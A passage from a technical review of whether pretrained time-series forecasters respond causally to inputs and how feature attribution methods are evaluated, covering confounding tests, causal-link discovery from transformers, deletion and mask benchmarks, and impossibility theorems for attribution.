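Raising advertising by 1 then raises the forecast by $\beta + \gamma g = 1.43$, although the true effect is 1. A shorter formula for $g$ in the paper's appendix, $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, would put the increase at 1.30 because it leaves out the persistence of advertising. The longer formula is correct, and it gives an average bias of 0.42 over the nine settings of one experiment, the figure Bai reports.

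However, the best possible forecaster's response at the first forecast step would be exactly 1, not 1.43. Sales at that step depend on demand one step earlier, which is the last value in the visible history, so the forecaster would not need to estimate it. It would need to estimate demand from the second step on. If the shop raises its whole advertising plan by 1, the true effect at the second step is 1.5, since half of the first step's gain carries over, but the best forecaster's response would be about 1.81. If past demand is also hidden, its response would be about 1.57 even at the first step.

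Bai's argument is therefore right when demand is hidden, but it doesn't explain a wrong answer at the first step when past demand is visible, because the forecaster has then failed to use the data it has.

### Four pretrained forecasters

Bai tested Chronos-2 from Amazon, TimesFM-2.5 from Google, TiRex-2 and TabPFN-TS. TimesFM-2.5 can use other series only through XReg, a linear regression add-on. Each forecaster received 512 past steps, and Bai set $\beta = 1$ and varied the strength of confounding.

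For each strength, the formula for least squares predicts a gap. The table gives the slopes of the measured gaps against these predictions. A slope of 1 means the forecaster is as confounded as least squares, and a slope of 0 means it isn't confounded. $R^2$ measures how closely the measured gaps follow a straight line.

| Forecaster | Slope, demand hidden ($R^2$) | Slope, past demand visible ($R^2$) | Gap left when future demand is supplied | Answer after a randomized history, demand hidden (truth: 1) |
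|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 (0.99) | 1.78 (0.83) | 58% | 0.84 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 (1.00) | 1.56 (0.83) | 107% | 0.95 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 (0.98) | Cannot use it | 89% | 0.88 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 1.26 (0.90) | 1.62 (0.96) | 88% | 1.32 |

The responses of all four forecasters were associational, and three were more confounded than least squares. Including past demand barely helped. Chronos-2's average gap fell from 0.77 to 0.73, and TiRex-2's stayed at 0.62. These results are for the first forecast step, where past demand is enough to determine the effect exactly.

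The slopes above 1 seem to come from ignoring persistence. A regression of sales on advertising alone also counts sales carried over from the previous day as an effect of advertising. In the worked case, this regression gives a slope of 2.32 after an observational history and 1.33 after a randomized one. The second slope nearly equals TimesFM's 1.32, as it should, because XReg is a regression of this kind. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 also match this regression much better than they match ordinary least squares.

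When future demand is supplied, any forecaster that uses it can get the correct answer, and least squares closes the gap completely. Chronos-2 made partial use of it. TiRex-2 relied on demand so heavily that it responded less to advertising. After a randomized history, its response fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when demand had its strongest effect on sales.

The forecasters' predictions also showed effects where there were none. With $\beta = 0$ and past demand visible, the average estimated effect was 0.47 for Chronos-2, 0.48 for TiRex-2 and 0.72 for TimesFM, while least squares would give 0.42. After randomized histories, the estimates were correctly close to zero. Longer histories didn't solve the problem. With 2,048 past steps and past demand visible, the gap for Chronos-2 was still 0.85.

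The test used only three linear equations, but the pattern was similar when Bai made them nonlinear. On DoTime, a separate benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast the level of the series better than every other method except an oracle. Yet they got the direction of an effect right in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a regression that did not adjust for confounders.

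### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Some wrong answers are unavoidable. Suppose that in two markets, advertising equals demand plus noise, each with variance 1, and nothing carries over from one day to the next. In the first market, sales equal advertising plus demand plus noise with variance 6.25. In the second, advertising has no effect, and sales equal three times demand plus noise with variance 2.25. In both markets, advertising has variance 2, sales have variance 11.25, and their covariance is 3. If demand and all the noise are normal, nobody can tell from advertising and sales alone whether the effect of advertising is 1 or 0.

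Bai used matched pairs of this kind to test whether forecasters lacked evidence or failed to use it. When demand was hidden, every forecaster gave nearly the same answer for both members of a pair, as it should. Supplying future demand makes the effects identifiable, and least squares then recovered 100% of the difference between the two effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%. This is the strongest evidence that the forecasters fail to use information they are given, because the test rules out insufficient data as the explanation.

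Bai also applied linear probes to the internal activations of two of the networks. For Chronos-2, one probe identified whether advertising had been randomized with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another recovered the true effect with an $R^2$ of 0.80 after randomized histories and 0.71 after observational ones. The results for TiRex-2 were similar. Bai concludes that the networks represent the effect but don't use it in their forecasts.

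The probes don't show that the network separates the true effect from the confounded slope. In these histories the true effect varied with a standard deviation of about 0.75, while the bias of least squares varied by only about 0.18, so a network that stored only the confounded slope would still let a probe recover the true effect with an $R^2$ of about 0.94. Consistent with this, a probe on Chronos-2 could not recover the size of the bias at all. The matched pairs are better evidence because both members of a pair have the same confounded slope.

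### Physical systems and a repair

The forecasters made a different mistake on real machines. Bai used recordings from a wind tunnel and a light tunnel built for testing causal methods. In the wind tunnel, the control was the load on the intake fan, the other input was the load on the exhaust fan, and the outcome was air pressure. Both loads followed random walks, so the full recordings show the true effect. But within a short window, two random walks are often correlated by chance, which biases an estimate of one load's effect that leaves out the other load.

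Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 showed only about a fifth to a half of the true effect in the wind tunnel, and their responses hardly depended on the chance correlation. When the future load on the exhaust fan was unknown, this made Chronos-2 more accurate than least squares, which followed the chance correlation closely (root mean squared errors of 11.3 and 34.8, respectively). The wind tunnel experiments had no common cause like demand, so they don't contradict the simulations, but they do show that a forecaster can also be wrong by responding too little.

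To repair Chronos-2, Bai trained it further on 3,000 simulated series with randomized controls, which took 5 to 8 minutes on a laptop. The gap shrank, but ordinary forecasts on a standard set of hourly series got worse. Mixing in artificial series of the kind used in the original training reduced this cost, and so did training only a small set of added weights:

| Further training | Gap reduction, past demand visible | Gap reduction, future demand supplied | Increase in forecast error, mean / median |
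|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 78% | 82% | 47% / 10% |
| All weights, with artificial series | 83% | 82% | 10% / 11% |
| Added weights only, with more artificial series | 52% | 61% | 1.4% / 2.9% |

The last version met a target set in advance, which was to reduce the gap by at least half while increasing error by at most 5%. Many earlier variants had failed on the same benchmark, so results on other data may be less favourable.

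The repair is also only partial. With past demand visible, the average answer after observational histories fell from 1.72 to 1.46, about the same as least squares at 1.42. When advertising had no effect, the repaired forecaster's answer was still 0.41. Training all the weights brought the answers closer to the truth, but Chronos-2 then recovered only 48% of the difference on the matched pairs, instead of 75%. This training also made the response in the light tunnel 1.6 to 2.1 times too large, and a user who relied on the smaller gap alone would miss both problems.

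### Reading causal links from a forecaster

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They train a transformer to predict the next value of each time series from the past values of all the series, then use attributions to find which past values directly cause which later ones.

Their theorem measures how sensitive the whole predicted distribution is to each past value. For series $j$ at lag $\ell$ and target series $i$, the measure is

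$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}} \log p(X_{i,t} \mid \text{past})\right)^{2}\right].$$

If the noise is normal with constant variance, $H$ is the average squared gradient of the forecast divided by that variance. Wang and colleagues prove that $H$ is positive exactly when the past value is a direct cause, under four main assumptions:

- Hidden variables don't create a link between the target and any past value that isn't one of its causes.
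- Causes act with a delay of at least one step.
- The window of past values is long enough to include all the direct causes.
- The data are faithful to the causal diagram.

The theorem also requires that past values can vary freely enough for the gradients to be well defined. It resembles the theorem by Cheng and colleagues, and both proofs work because the rest of the past adds no information once the direct causes are known. Under these assumptions, Granger causality and real causation coincide. The theorem applies to any model that has learned the true distribution, whatever its architecture.

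In the experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced plain gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit from the network's output back to its input. For each series, they reported the three highest-scoring past values as causes, matching the average number of causes in the simulated systems. They evaluated the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) with recall (the share of real links found).

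With ten series and linear equations, the transformer found every real link and had an F1 of 0.95, the highest score possible under the rule of three causes per series. With nonlinear equations, its average F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.73, depending on the type of function. PCMCI, an older method based on independence tests, scored between 0.36 and 0.62.

When the simulated systems contained hidden variables, F1 fell:

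| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to false links that the transformer learns because it can't represent hidden variables. A simpler explanation is the rule, which reports 30 links for ten series however many are real. Judging by the reported error counts, there were about 27 real links among the observed series with no hidden variables and about 13 with ten hidden variables. Finding all 13 and reporting 30 gives a precision of 0.44. The whole decline therefore follows from the rule, so the test can't show how much damage hidden causes do.

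They also tested the approach on three benchmarks derived from real air quality, traffic and medical data, using a simplified transformer with an added penalty that favours fewer links. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72 respectively. A plain two-layer network scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on transformers.

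### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems are compatible. Wang and colleagues assume that hidden variables create no misleading links, while Bai's main test hides a variable that creates one. Bai also proves that an ideal forecaster would give the correct effect if it were supplied with future demand. Both therefore imply that an ideal forecaster's response is causal if its inputs block the back-door paths, and may not be otherwise.

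Bai's three series also break another assumption, because advertising affects sales within the same step. A forecaster given only past values would respond to yesterday's advertising, since yesterday's advertising predicts today's. The method would then report a direct link from yesterday's advertising to today's sales, although the effect passes entirely through today's advertising.

The experiments also differ in that Wang and colleagues test whether a link exists, while Bai measures how strong it is. A forecaster that estimates an effect of 1 as 1.7 still gets the link right. A method that only looks for links would detect such an error only when the true effect is zero.

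The remaining difference is how close real forecasters come to the ideal. Wang and colleagues trained a new network on each system, using 50,000 to a million time steps, whereas Chronos-2 must infer an unfamiliar system from a few hundred. When they tested Chronos-2 on three linear datasets without training it on them, it recovered the links less accurately. They judged pretrained forecasters not yet practical for this purpose. This agrees with Bai's finding that the forecasters failed even when they had the information they needed.

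The theorems therefore offer a shop little reassurance about an ordinary sales record, because managers usually set advertising in response to things the record leaves out, such as a rumour about a competitor. Setting advertising at random for a while removes that link from the history. In Bai's simulations with randomized advertising, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 came within about 20% of the true effect unless they were also given future demand.

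### Equally good forecasts with different responses

Even with no hidden variables, accurate forecasts don't show that a model has learned the right causes. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance records to predict the cost of damage to a car. Both were 98.6% accurate. The six inputs with the largest responses in the logistic regression all described direct causes of the cost, such as the damage itself and theft. But in the random forest, a severe accident ranked fourth, although accidents affect the cost only through the damage.

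*Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (Wang and Liu, 2026) studies this problem in marketing models, which companies use both to forecast sales and to divide credit for them among advertising channels. Some of these models learn a graph of which channels affect sales and which affect other channels, then forecast with a network called a decoder. The company uses the graph to assign credit, but the decoder may forecast without using the graph, for example from past sales. Wang and Liu call this *attribution bypass*.

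Like the predictors $f_1$ and $f_3$ in the previous section, two decoders can agree on every series in the data and still respond differently when somebody changes one channel.

Wang and Liu built a decoder in which information can pass between series only along the links of a graph they supply. They trained it with different graphs on simulated data, then altered the history of one series at a time and recorded which forecasts changed. They scored how well these responses matched the true links, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance:

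| Graph supplied to the decoder | Mean squared error, seven steps | Match with the true links |
|---|---|---|
| The true graph | 0.004 | 0.807 |
| No links | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| Every possible link | 0.004 | −0.047 |

Equal accuracy did not guarantee equal responses. The decoders' structure helps explain the first two rows. A decoder without links can't pass anything from one series to another, so it has no responses to match, and a decoder with only the true links can respond only along them. The last row is more informative because that decoder was free to learn the true links, but they weren't needed for accurate forecasts. The decoder without links forecast just as well, so each series was apparently predictable from its own past.

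In another test, Wang and Liu kept a trained decoder's weights fixed and replaced its dense learned graph with the true one. The match rose from −0.044 to 0.894, but the mean squared error also rose slightly, from 0.336 to 0.360. Anyone choosing between the graphs by forecasting error would have kept the wrong one. Wang and Liu don't claim that their scores measure causal effects in a real market, which would require further assumptions about confounders.

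### Scoring a predictor's links against the world's

Redden, Wang and Li (2026) make a similarly limited claim in *Causal-INSIGHT*. Their method looks for the links that a trained forecaster relies on, and they say these are the real causal links only under further assumptions, including that there are no hidden confounders.

Causal-INSIGHT sets one series to an extreme value, usually its maximum, at a single time step and reruns the forecaster. The largest change in another series' forecast measures the strength of the link, and the time of that change gives the delay. After repeating this for every series, the method ranks the links. It sets the number to keep by hiding the inputs that a candidate graph leaves out and measuring how much worse the forecasts become, with a penalty for each link. It keeps only the stronger direction between any two series, so it can't report that two series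 affect each other.

Redden and colleagues applied Causal-INSIGHT to several forecasters, including CausalFormer, a transformer designed to find causal links in time series. CausalFormer has its own procedure for reading links from the trained network. Replacing it with Causal-INSIGHT changed F1 from 0.66 to 0.67 on simulated brain scans and from 0.71 to 0.73 on a simulated chaotic system. The median F1 improvement across all the datasets was 0.014, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.124). The estimated delays improved much more, with the median share of correct delays among correctly found links rising by 0.30.

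These scores compare the links with the true graph of each simulated system, although the claim is that the links describe the forecaster. If a forecaster has learned to rely on a proxy, a method that correctly reports this scores lower than one that misses it. The improvement in delays is still good evidence for Causal-INSIGHT, because the true delays are unlikely to show up in a forecaster's responses unless the forecaster has learned them. A low score would be harder to interpret, since either the method or the forecaster could be at fault.

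## What would count as the true causal effect of an input on a prediction

Anyone with access to a trained network can measure the exact effect of any fully specified change to its inputs by making the change and rerunning the network. But researchers still have no set of correct attributions against which to test their methods. They use several substitutes, and a method that does well on one often does badly on another.

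The difficulty is specifying the change to the input. Suppose a network estimates a patient's risk of death, $p$, from two heart rate readings, $x_1$ from an hour ago and $x_2$ from now, both in standard deviations from the average. It calculates the log odds of death, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as $-2 + x_1 + x_2$. In patients, the latest reading is 0.8 times the earlier one plus noise. A patient with both readings at 2 has log odds of 2, which is a risk of 88%.

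| Change | Risk before | Risk after | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading from 2 to 0 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| Latest reading from 2 to 1 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| Both readings from 2 to 0 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| Earlier reading from 2 to 0, latest held at 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| Earlier reading from 2 to 0, latest responds | 88% | 17% | 71 |
| Latest reading from 2 to 0, for a patient whose earlier reading was −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 |

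In the fifth row, the noise keeps its actual value of 0.4, so the latest reading falls to 0.4. All six effects are exact. To arrive at one of them, somebody has to choose:

1. the variable that changes, which can be a single time point, a longer segment, or a concept such as "getting worse" that no single input records;
2. the two values to compare;
3. what the other inputs do meanwhile, which can be to stay fixed, vary as usual or respond;
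4. the cases to average over, if any;
5. the scale on which to measure the output.

The choice of scale is easy to overlook, but it can change which patient shows the larger effect. The first and last rows show the same change for two different patients. In percentage points, the latest reading matters almost four times as much for the first patient. As a ratio of risks, it matters more for the second, whose risk falls by a factor of 6.6, compared with 1.8 for the first. In log odds, the effect is exactly 2 for both.

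### Planting the answer in the data

One substitute for ground truth is an artificial dataset in which the researcher knows where the useful information is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes software for making such datasets. Each time series is the sum of a background, such as random noise, and a feature that distinguishes the classes. In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps and contains either a smooth pulse or a burst of oscillation in a 30-step window at a random position. The software records the window as a mask.

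After training a classifier on the data, the researcher compares its attributions with the mask. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the window. For a window of K steps, *relevance rank accuracy* is the number of the K top-ranked steps that fall inside it.

The mask describes what the data contain, which may differ from what the network learned. Suppose a researcher plants two identical pulses in every series of one class, at steps 11 to 20 and 61 to 70, and none in the other class. Either pulse is enough to classify every series correctly, but the trained network happens to use only the first. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the first pulse, so it covers half the mask and its area under the ROC curve is 0.75. An attribution that spreads the credit evenly over both pulses covers the whole mask and scores 1, even though the network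 ignores the second pulse.

Splitting credit evenly between the two pulses is wrong only as a description of what the network reads. Under the conditional rule, both pulses deserve credit because each can be inferred from the other. A mask is therefore a better standard for scores that measure information than for scores that describe the network's computation.

Baer acknowledges that the approach assumes an accurate classifier probably relies on the planted feature if that feature is the only difference between the classes. An accidental difference can break this assumption. For example, a pulse raises the average of its series, while an oscillation doesn't. Rescaling every series to a mean of zero therefore slightly lowers the points outside the window in series with a pulse, but not in those with an oscillation. A network could then tell the classes apart without using the window. Even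 without such an accident, the assumption isn't specific enough when there are two pulses, because high accuracy doesn't show which pulse the network uses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test included a case of this kind, in which a GRU learned in training to ignore an informative third number.

Zheng and colleagues planted signals in artificial series for forecasting models. Each series has 96 past steps, and in about half of the channels a six-step pulse affects the future. A mask marks the pulse. In one version, they also add a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the channel. The copy helps predict the future, but the mask leaves it out.

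Their own forecaster selects a few stretches of the series and reads only those, apart from the overall level, scale and seasonal pattern, so its selection is always a faithful account of what it reads. But its score against the mask depended on a training setting that penalizes reading more. Under a weak penalty, the forecaster selected the copy, and the area under the curve was between 0.09 and 0.36, far worse than chance. Under a stronger penalty, it was between 0.85 and 0.88. The explanations were equally faithful in both cases, so the scores differed because the forecaster had changed.

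PatchDecomp, a rival forecasting model, calculates each forecast as an exact sum of contributions from stretches of the input. These contributions scored 0.90 without the copy and 0.82 with it. Zheng and colleagues say the score dropped because PatchDecomp used the copy. If they are right, the contributions scored lower because they correctly reflected what the model used.

A mask can also mark more of the input than a forecaster needs. In a third version, the future depends on how far a 24-step ramp rises. The mask covers the whole ramp, but a forecaster may need only part of it to work out the rise, and no method scored above 0.69. Zheng and colleagues present these tests as evidence of faithfulness that doesn't depend on altering inputs. The tests are better evidence of whether a forecaster relies on the part of the data that its designers wanted it to use.

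### Deleting the inputs that an attribution ranks highest

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) distinguishes two tests. Comparing attributions with a mask tests whether they find the features that separate the classes, while deletion tests whether the network's predictions depend on the inputs with high attributions. Deletion is therefore closer to what most people mean by faithfulness.

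To calculate a deletion score, a researcher ranks the inputs by attribution, replaces the top inputs (for example, the top 10%), and records how much the prediction changes. This change is the *comprehensiveness* of the ranking and should be large. If the researcher instead keeps the top inputs and replaces all the others, the change is called *sufficiency* and should be small.

Both tests need a replacement for the removed inputs. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tried three options on networks that predict outcomes for intensive care patients from 48 hours of records. They replaced a measurement with the same patient's nearest measurement of that variable, replaced it with the variable's median over all patients, or deleted it from the record. The table gives average comprehensiveness for one of their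 five networks. TI-SAE, their own method, explains a prediction through patterns it finds in the network's internal activations. Attention uses the weights the network gives each measurement.

| Replacement | TI-SAE | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest measurement | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Median | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| Deleted | 0.197 | 0.112 | 0.191 |

The order of the three methods is different in every row. Some of the margins are small, but the reversal is clearer on another network, where TI-SAE led integrated gradients 0.043 to 0.031 with the nearest measurement and trailed 0.038 to 0.069 with the median. The same switch occurred on three of the five networks. Part of the reason is probably that Yeo and colleagues used the medians as the baseline for integrated gradients, which matched one of the three tests. Zhao and colleagues' Shapley rankings had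 a similar advantage when averages replaced the deleted values.

The three replacements also measure different effects. Deleting a blood test from the record implies that nobody did the test, which can be informative because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Replacing a result with the median shows the effect of its being unusual, and replacing it with the nearest measurement shows only the effect of the difference between the two readings. Yeo and colleagues prefer the nearest measurement because it produces the most realistic records. But, like the blurring in Dynamask, it can't remove a constant level, such as lactate that was high throughout.

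The score can also depend on the class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found that a replacement could work much better for one class than for another. The replacements with the best average results often had the largest differences between classes.

For example, suppose a network calls a series abnormal if any value exceeds 3. Replacing the spike in an abnormal series with zero changes the prediction, but replacing values in a normal series with zeros never does. Every attribution for a normal series therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, whether it is right or wrong. The paper recommends testing each case with several replacements aimed at different classes.

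Even with an ideal replacement for deleted inputs, a deletion score depends on whether the network relies on a few inputs or many. Suppose a forecaster predicts the average of the last 100 values, and each value is 1 above its baseline. The correct attribution gives them equal shares. Deleting any 20 values removes 20% of the effect (comprehensiveness), and keeping only 20 removes 80% (sufficiency). Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is −0.6, and no ranking of the values could score higher.

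Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this with DLinear, a linear forecaster whose attributions follow exactly from its weights. Those attributions scored 0.39, 0.52 and 0.84 on three datasets, out of a maximum of about 1. Their own forecaster, trained to read no more than about a fifth of the input, scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The comparison shows that their forecaster depends on few inputs, but it isn't evidence that DLinear's attributions are any less accurate.

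### Predictors with known coefficients

A researcher can also write the predictor by hand. For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ with independent inputs, a baseline of zero and both inputs at 1, nearly everyone would accept scores of 2 and 3.

The agreement ends when the inputs interact. With a third term, the function becomes $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ and the output is 9. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 if $x_2$ is 0, and 6 if $x_2$ is 1. The Shapley formula averages the two and gives 4. We know every coefficient and can calculate any effect, but we can't determine from them which of these numbers is the effect of $x_1$. When inputs are correlated, we must also decide whether the function's behaviour outside the data counts. The "correct" score of zero for $x_1$ under $f_3$, one of the three small time-series predictors, depended on deciding that it doesn't.

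These tests are still useful for finding software bugs, and a method that fails on a linear predictor is unlikely to be reliable on a network. Passing is weaker evidence, because most attribution methods describe linear predictors correctly, but many of them give conflicting results on networks.

### Counterfactual texts

Networks that read text make the choice of variable harder. A recruiter may want to know how an applicant's education affected a network's rating of a personal statement, but education is spread over many words, and one can rewrite them in countless ways. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the effect of changing a concept $C$ to $c'$ in one text as

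$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\ \mathcal{E} = \varepsilon] - f(x_\varepsilon).$$

Here $x_\varepsilon$ is the original text, and $\varepsilon$ stands for all the background circumstances that shaped it, which must stay the same. Nobody knows those circumstances for a text that a person wrote.

For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, human editors rewrote restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. The resulting change in a network's output serves as the reference effect. Toker and colleagues object that the edited reviews only approximate the text that a real change in the concept would have produced.

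LIBERTy simulates the whole process instead. Its three datasets cover CVs, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. For the CVs, a structural causal model links concepts such as gender, education and work experience. The language model GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the concept values, a template and details about the applicant. To change the applicant's gender, the simulation keeps the same noise, template and details, recalculates education and experience where they depend on gender, and has GPT-4o rewrite the statement. GPT-4o always picks its most probable next word, so chance adds no further differences between the two texts.

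CEBaB and LIBERTy rank explanation methods in opposite orders. One family of methods asks a language model to rewrite the text with the concept changed. Another, matching, looks for an existing text that has the changed concept and is otherwise similar. Rewriting did better on CEBaB. On LIBERTy, the best matching method ordered pairs of effects correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 49% for rewriting, which is about chance. Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB tests how well a method imitates human editing, since people and language models both tend to change as little of the text as possible.

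That criticism is fair, but the reversal may also reflect a change in what the benchmarks measure. A person making the smallest possible edit to a statement changes the gender and leaves the education alone, which gives something close to a direct effect. The simulation lets education change with gender, so it gives a total effect. If a network's prediction depends on education but not directly on gender, the direct effect is zero and the total effect isn't. Toker and colleagues told the rewriting model which concepts should respond to the change, but the model had no access to the simulation's equations, whereas the texts used for matching came from the simulation itself.

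They also argue that the simulated world doesn't have to be realistic, because an explanation describes the network. This is reasonable for comparing methods within a single simulation, but the reference effects depend on the simulation's equations as well as the network. If the equations linked gender to education more strongly, the same network would show a larger effect of gender.

The simulation provides both the effect on the prediction and the effect in the simulated world, each measured as the total change in the class probabilities. An applicant's age had an effect of 0.91 on the applicant's simulated quality. Its effect on the rating was 0.61 for DeBERTa, which was trained on the simulated data, and 0.36 for GPT-4o, which was not. An explanation of GPT-4o that gave the effect in the simulated world would therefore report 0.91 instead of 0.36.

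### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start from the questions people use attributions to answer. A loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their chance of approval. A radiologist wants to know whether a network's output changes at all when a watermark on an X-ray changes. Both questions are about how the network behaves near one case, and both have definite answers.

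The main theorem covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the predictor is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

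A positive attribution score doesn't show that increasing the input would raise the output. For example, two predictors might each have one input $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as $x$ goes to 1. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet a small increase in $x$ above 1 raises the first predictor's output and, if the slope continues, lowers the second's. If a predictor's output instead rises from 0 and returns to 0 at $x = 1$, the input's score is 0 even though the output is changing quickly there.

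The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the case and any score, one can keep that behaviour and bend the predictor elsewhere until the input gets that score. This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and a set of possible predictors that allows simple piecewise linear bends. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the second requirement.

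Suppose a user has to decide from the score alone which of two behaviours a network has. For each behaviour, take the user's chance of being right on the least favourable network with that behaviour. According to the theorem, these two chances can't add up to more than 1, the same total as for tossing a coin.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of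 the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

This is strong evidence against a common way of reading the scores. They can still be correct as shares of the difference between this prediction and the baseline, which is how they are defined. Switching to another value function wouldn't solve the problem. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when inputs are correlated, because they aren't linear in this sense. But the example with the two curves applies to all three value functions, since they coincide when there is only one input.

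Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the question exactly and then test it on the network. To find out whether an output is sensitive to an input, one can run the network at random values of that input within the range of interest. If the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, it can't depart from its usual value and return at once, so random trials are likely to catch a departure. For a departure of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of length $\delta$, they give the chance that $n$ trials detect it as

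$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect the departure 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would require roughly 20,000 runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete at once. Here "complete" has a different meaning, that the ranking never leaves two inputs tied. The example with two planted pulses shows why. One training run may produce a network that uses the first pulse, and another run a network that uses the second. A faithful ranking puts a different pulse first for each network, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same either misdescribes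 one of the networks or leaves the two pulses tied. Each network has a correct answer, but that answer can differ between networks trained on the same data.

### One true effect or many

Fixing the estimand is enough to establish ground truth if it specifies what every input does, because we can then run the network to find the effect. If other inputs respond to the change, the effect also depends on how they respond. The effect of 71 percentage points in the first table assumes that the earlier heart rate caused the later one. If a fever had raised both readings and neither affected the other, the effect would be 38 points. Which figure is right for this patient depends on what caused the readings, and running the network can't reveal that. Claims about a network's mechanism can also remain open after somebody has stated them precisely, because several mechanisms may pass the same tests.

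It also seems right to conclude that no estimand deserves to be called *the* true effect. A nurse deciding whether to repeat a doubtful reading needs the effect of changing that reading alone, while a doctor considering a drug that slows the heart needs an effect that includes changes in later readings. The average of the two effects would help neither of them. If a benchmark treated one effect as the truth, methods that correctly estimate the other would score lower.

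Some scores are still better than others. If a network never reads an input, changing that input while the others stay fixed has no effect, whatever values, cases and scale a researcher chooses. A researcher can create such an input by cutting its connections to the network, then check that a method for explaining the network gives it a score of zero. Other findings also hold across different choices. In the heart rate example, all six effects have the same sign, although their sizes range from 10 to 76 points.

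Direct testing also can't fully replace attributions. The hospital network with 1,488 inputs has more than a million pairs of inputs, and far more segments and combinations, so somebody has to decide which changes to test, and attributions can suggest where to start. But a score of zero is a poor reason to leave an input out, because the output may still be changing quickly at that point.
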